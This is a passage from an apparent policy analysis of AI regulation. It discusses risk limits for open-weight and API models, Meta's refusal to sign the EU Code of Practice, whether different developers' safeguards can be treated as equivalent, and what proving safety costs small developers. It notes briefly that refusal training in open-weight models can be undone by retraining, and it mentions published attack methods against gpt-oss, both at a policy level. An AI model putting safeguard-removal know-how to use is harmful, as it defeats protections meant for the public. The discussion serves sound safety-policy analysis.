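Staged release still requires a risk limit. "Demonstrated safety" could mean 0.01 additional attacks a year or 10 a year, and a developer can't know which evidence to collect until someone sets the limit.

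### Why Meta refused the EU Code

Meta's stated reasons for refusing to sign the EU Code of Practice could also have come from a company with only closed models, although the refusal is sometimes taken as a sign that the Code is unfair to open-weight developers. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who said that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also shared other companies' concern that the Code would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back businesses that build on such AI.

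Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, since the Code leaves open how much risk is acceptable. But refusing to sign doesn't give Meta more certainty, because Meta still has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Whether the Code exceeds the Act is a legal question that a court could answer. Kaplan's statement gave no evidence for his prediction about European development.

Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code despite having published open weights. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but the Commission declined.

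These signatures suggest that open-weight developers can accept the Code's procedures. They are little evidence of whether those developers could meet an equal risk limit, because the Code doesn't set one. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* described Mistral's published safety framework as covering only input moderation, with no tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Would other developers adopt better safeguards?

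Requiring a result but letting developers choose how to achieve it could raise standards among companies that can't copy their rivals' safeguards. If API companies begin checking customers' identities, an open-weight developer can dismiss the practice as irrelevant to its product. A rule that required the same result as identity checks would make the developer find another way to achieve it. But the freedom to choose could also let a company describe a weak practice as equivalent to a strong one.

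Few developers have followed others' good practice so far. OpenAI published its method for attacking gpt-oss in August 2025, but Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The review of 37 open-weight model families described earlier still found the same pattern in April 2026.

Legal pressure may work better. Tencent and Alibaba seem to have responded differently to China's draft export ban, as supporters of letting developers choose how to meet a target would predict. But this is a single episode involving a draft law, and either company may also have had commercial reasons.

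There is no direct evidence yet that developers would relabel weak safeguards under an equivalence rule for catastrophic misuse, because no regulator has applied one for long enough. Muse Spark Open shows how relabelling could become a problem. Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. It says the results demonstrate strong safeguards and the model met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. The announcement doesn't include results on how the model behaves if someone retrains it, and Meta has promised to release its full evaluation report later.

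If an open-weight model's extra training mainly taught it to refuse requests, a regulator shouldn't accept that training as equivalent to monitoring, since users could undo it quickly. The model may well be safe enough anyway. API developers could also present weak safeguards as strong ones, for example by claiming credit for monitoring when they keep no records for some customers. The regulator would have to judge both kinds of safeguard by the attacks they prevent, and publish its reasons so that competitors can challenge them.

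An equal limit could also reduce competition on price. The Manhattan Institute points out that many companies can host the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. If a limit kept the most useful models behind APIs, customers would have fewer suppliers and might pay more. Closed developers would gain from this even if the regulator had set the limit solely to protect the public. The regulator could respond by using competition law or funding better safeguards for open models, without accepting more attacks.

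### The cost of proof for small developers

A small developer with a safe model may be unable to afford the evidence that it is safe. The lightest of the outside audits described earlier costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is 15% to 30% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million a year, but about 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. An open-weight developer may find it especially hard to recover the cost, because anyone can use its model without paying.

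Small developers also have fewer ready-made tools. François and colleagues report that safety tools for open models often duplicate each other or don't work together, which adds to development time and cost. Companies that build on closed models usually get filters as part of the API. These findings concern the cost of deploying safeguards. There are still no public figures on what small developers would spend to prove that they meet a risk limit.

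Anthropic supports an exemption for less capable models, which fits the risk better than the revenue thresholds in California and New York. A university that trains a small model could pass a cheap screening test and stop there, while a start-up with a highly capable model would need the full evaluation. Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but Anthropic can afford tests that many of its competitors can't.

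Public funding could allow models to be tested when they need it, even if their developers can't afford it. The open letter and NVIDIA call for investment in shared evaluation tools, and a government laboratory could retrain and test a small developer's model at no charge. In the United States, the decision not to safety-test open-weight models spares their developers an official review, but it also denies small developers a free way to show that their models are safe.
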